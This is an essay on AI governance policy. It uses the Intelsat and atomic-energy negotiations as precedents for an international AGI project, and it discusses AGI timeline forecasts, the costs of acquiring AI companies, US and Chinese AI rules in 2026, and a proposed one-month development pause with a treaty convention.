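In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. They suggested a moon landing and a worldwide satellite system, and he announced both in May. In August 1962, Congress passed the law needed for the satellite system, which became Intelsat, and the founding governments signed its first agreements in August 1964.

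Forethought found that the United States had no serious plan for Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, when it committed to it. The US led in satellites and no ally had put much pressure on it to share, but it wanted to win over developing countries and needed other governments to build ground stations or at least allow them. It was also in a hurry, because telephone companies planned to lay many more transatlantic cables by 1966, which might have taken Intelsat's customers. The US government therefore pressed AT&T to tell its European partners that the company preferred satellites.

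The talks went faster because few parties took part. Within a month of the 1962 law, the US government decided to leave out the UN and developing countries, partly because it feared that the Soviet Union would delay everything. The European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that they lacked the technology. They negotiated as a bloc, which strengthened their position and reduced the number of parties negotiating.

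Both sides could also postpone their hardest disagreements because the first agreements were temporary. Europe accepted American control for a few years in return for a promise to renegotiate. Everyone expected the American lead to have shrunk by then. The United States cared most about the early years, when Intelsat would choose its type of satellite. Negotiations for the permanent agreements began in February 1969, and those agreements took effect four years later. Settling everything at the start would probably have taken at least that long.

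The first launch came only eight months after the signing, because COMSAT, the American company that managed the system, had already ordered the satellite.

| | International control of atomic energy | Intelsat |
|---|---|---|
| US commitment | November 1945 | May 1961 |
| Detailed plan | March 1946 | None before the law of August 1962 |
| Parties whose agreement mattered most | The United States and its main rival | The United States and its allies |
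| Terms | Permanent, introduced in stages | Temporary, with a promise to renegotiate |
| Result | No agreement | Agreement in August 1964, global coverage in 1969 |

### Why AGI would be harder to share than satellites

AGI's military value would probably slow the talks most. In the 1960s, American arms export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military satellite programmes. AGI would be harder than satellites to divide into civilian and military parts, since the same system could run a company's accounts and plan an attack. Forethought suggests starting with the Five Eyes countries and giving later members less access to the technology.

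Private ownership would also cause delay. Governments had subsidised telephone networks and negotiated over them for half a century before Intelsat, so officials knew what they were agreeing to build. For AGI, they would have to hire experts quickly, mostly from the companies they were negotiating with.

The size of the gains could make an agreement easier or harder to reach. Forethought puts the satellite communications market at about $23 billion today and the AI market at more than $600 billion. Even 1% of AGI could be worth an enormous amount, so allies might accept a small share, but the United States might not want to give it away.

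The United States also depends on its allies more than it did in the 1960s, since it needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to get advanced chips. This gives it a better reason to share, but it also gives the allies a reason to hold out for better terms. Intelsat's talks were fast partly because the Europeans had little to bargain with.

The temporary terms might be the hardest part to copy. In 1964 the United States expected its lead to shrink, so it gave up little by promising to share power later. If American leaders expect AGI to increase their lead, they would give up far more by making the same promise, and their allies would have less reason to believe it.

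### How much time is left?

If Congress passed a law in January 2027 and the talks went as fast as Intelsat's, governments would sign in January 2029. Intelsat took three years and three months from Kennedy's announcement, so at that pace a similar announcement in January 2027 would lead to a signing in April 2030. CERN took five years, which would mean the end of 2031.

| Forecast | What it covers | When |
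|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Shane Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% likely before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 for the median expert, 2047 for the median superforecaster |

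The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* contains its forecast and also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reported Legg's estimate, which he called provisional, and The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reported Hassabis's.

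The slower dates come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute, which polled its panel in April and May. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The institute asked when AI would beat strong professionals in every office job, which is a demanding milestone because AI could do most research long before then. Respondents also had to assume that the milestone would arrive this century. The panel may still be right that the last few occupations will take decades. But the date that matters most for a joint project is when AI can do AI research, because an intelligence explosion could begin then.

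The faster forecasts have been unstable. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had moved his median date for a related milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. At that milestone, an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Forecasts that move by more than a year in a few months could move back. Legg and Hassabis also work for a company that benefits when people believe AGI is close. But most recent changes have been towards earlier dates, and a government that waits for forecasters to agree may have no time left to negotiate.

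Even if the fast forecasts are right, a late treaty might still let its members stop an intelligence explosion before it ran its full course, or share control of what it produced. But they would get worse terms, because they would be negotiating with companies and a host government that already had the most valuable systems.

### Buying, hiring or stopping the companies

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and ended the day with a market value of about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Two weeks later, Fortune reported that the shares were about 45% above their offer price, which implies a value of roughly $2.2 trillion. Buying Anthropic alone would cost more than four times Leicht's whole budget for a middle-power project, and governments would then still have to deal with Google, OpenAI and the others.

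MacAskill would avoid this cost by hiring companies instead of buying them. But the project would own the models, and Anthropic's shareholders invested expecting Anthropic to own them. A company that won the contract would want compensation for losing that ownership, and one that did not would lose its frontier business altogether. Governments may regulate a dangerous product without paying for every lost profit, but the US Constitution requires compensation if they take property. Lawsuits over whether the government had regulated the companies or taken their property could easily last longer than the two years Intelsat needed.

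Governments might reduce the opposition by letting companies own part of the project, as the US did with COMSAT. The 1962 law divided COMSAT's shares equally between telecommunications carriers and the public, and gave each group six of the 15 seats on the board. AT&T lost the chance of a monopoly but could own part of the new system. MacAskill similarly proposes giving AI companies shares without votes. Companies would find this more attractive before they had earned large profits from AGI.

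The cost of compute also makes an early start attractive, if Forethought is right that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. That figure may be too high, because Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said in December that outsiders had usually overestimated the compute behind its models. Cheaper training would make a joint project easier to afford, but companies would also need government money less and so have less reason to accept government control.

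### What governments chose in 2026

At the American government's request, six companies agreed under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The government could act within months because the commitments are voluntary and leave every company in charge of its own models.

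Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals from members of Congress for stronger government powers. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

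None of the three had become law by early December. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, which makes a strong law more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature. If the SAFE AI Act passed in mid-2027, most of it would take effect around the end of 2028, hardly sooner than a treaty would if it followed Intelsat's timetable. A regulator would help a later joint project, because its evaluators would already know the companies' models and staff, but it might also persuade Congress that no joint project was needed.

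China is making its own AI rules. On 3 November its economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering an AI system's whole life, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The same month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. This suggests that people close to the leadership take the danger seriously, which any treaty with China would require. But governments can agree on the danger without agreeing to share a laboratory. Stimson and Stalin's diplomats all said that atomic energy needed international control, yet their governments never agreed on how to control it.

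The Accord, the three bills and China's plans would all leave separate developers in place, and none would begin joint development of AGI.

MacAskill thinks the choice in Washington depends on what leaders expect from AI. If they expect it to matter about as much as electricity or the internet, an international project mainly offers them a way to share costs. If they expect an intelligence explosion, they might accept much larger sacrifices, and threats from allies would become more believable. He considers a joint project more likely in the second case, but thinks the first case is more likely to occur.

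### A one-month pause as a fallback

MacAskill has also described a smaller step that would not require a joint project first. The United States would promise to pause frontier development for one month when AI reached a certain level. During that month it would host a convention to write treaties for the intelligence explosion. Delegates would discuss limits on further AI development, new weapons, space resources, the rights of digital minds, and how to protect democracy once machines could replace soldiers and police officers.

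A panel of experts would decide when to begin, guided by technical tests, investment figures and economic data. They would have to act before AI could escape control and before one country became too strong for others to threaten, but not until politicians could see that something extraordinary was near. Other countries could send delegates if they also verifiably paused and did not try to steal model weights. The United States would probably still make the final decisions.

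The plan has several advantages. It would give politicians a definite moment to act, whereas they can always put off responding to a gradual change. A month is short enough that the United States would keep most of its lead. If that lead is about six months, the pause would use up a sixth of it. Delegates could also extend the pause if they needed to, and use the AI available at the time to draft and compare proposals.

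The trigger for a pause would be hard to set. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that small changes in the wording of a test can greatly change a model's score, and that a model that passes a test for a dangerous ability is not necessarily dangerous. A company could therefore dispute any result. The panel would also need to see unreleased models. If the experts set the threshold too low, they could waste the pause on a false alarm, and governments would be less willing to pause again.

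Enforcing the pause on the United States would be even harder. MacAskill suggests that AI researchers could agree to stop work if their government broke its promise. A strike might have worked in 2023, but it becomes less effective as AI agents take over the research. Foreign governments could threaten the chip supply or the data centres, which is partly why MacAskill wants the convention to happen early.

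A month is also very little time for diplomacy. The San Francisco conference that completed the UN Charter took two months in 1945, starting from a draft the great powers had prepared the year before. Delegates to an AI convention would need finished texts before they arrived. An intelligence explosion that took weeks could be largely over by the time they signed anything, while one that took decades would leave time for ordinary negotiations. MacAskill expects it to take months or a few years.

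The treaties might have no force afterwards, because the United States could soon be powerful enough to ignore them. MacAskill replies that the United States might keep its word anyway, and that delegates could require that an international collaboration do all further development. That would revive the joint project, but governments would have to set it up during the pause or extend the pause until they had. In its own summary of the convention, Forethought says it is unclear whether enforcement would work.

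### Drafting plans before a crisis

MacAskill's main reason for publishing a treaty now is that a sudden event might make governments want one quickly. The history of 1946 partly supports this. Zaidi and Dafoe find that governments take radical proposals seriously when a new technology is spectacularly disruptive and people feel that ordinary politics has failed. Both were true after Hiroshima, but the opportunity was brief. By the time Lilienthal's group finished its report in March 1946, news of a Soviet spy ring had broken and Churchill had warned of an "iron curtain" across Europe.

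Officials had wasted some of the time before that. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, had recommended international inspections in September 1944. A year later, when Secretary of War Henry Stimson raised the subject at a crucial meeting, his memorandum was so unclear that some of those present thought he wanted to give the Soviet Union the bomb. A good draft ready in August 1945 would at least have avoided that confusion.

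The two precedents suggest, though, that political will matters more than drafts. The atomic negotiators had a detailed plan and failed, while Kennedy committed the United States to a satellite system with hardly any plan for sharing it and succeeded. Officials can usually find a workable text once the leading country wants an agreement, but even an excellent text will probably be ignored if that country or its rival does not want an agreement.

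The best argument for drafting an agreement anyway is that governments may have little time to do it later. Kennedy's officials had three years to work out the details, but an AGI crisis might allow only three months. MacAskill's own draft leaves out the rule that six founders must agree to major decisions, and this small omission could let the United States control the project alone in its first years. Readers can find such a mistake now, but tired negotiators might miss it in a crisis and sign the agreement.

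Preparing drafts is also risky, because a frightened government may adopt whatever plan is ready. If every draft is for a single AGI project, a single project becomes more likely, even where regulating several companies would be safer. Public support may also depend on the kind of shock. Gagarin's flight made Americans want to win, and they responded with a fast project among allies. A disaster caused by AI might instead create support for a ban. Governments should therefore have several drafts, including Scher and colleagues' treaty, which would halt AGI development without setting up a joint project. Scher and colleagues give reasons and precedents for each article, and add that a precedent shows only that governments can adopt a measure, not that it will work.

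Explaining the reasons for a plan's terms is useful because someone else may present it. Baruch took over a report he had not written and changed the parts meant to make it acceptable to Moscow. A treaty that stated which countries each term protected would make such changes harder to overlook.

Some of the preparation would also take few people and little time. Five people wrote the Acheson–Lilienthal report in seven weeks, and a similar group could settle the terms for compensating companies, choose sites for secure data centres and draft the laws that each founding country would need. Other preparations take longer but would help even if no joint project followed. Governments could start recording where advanced chips are, train evaluators who can work inside the companies, and practise shutting down a dangerous model.
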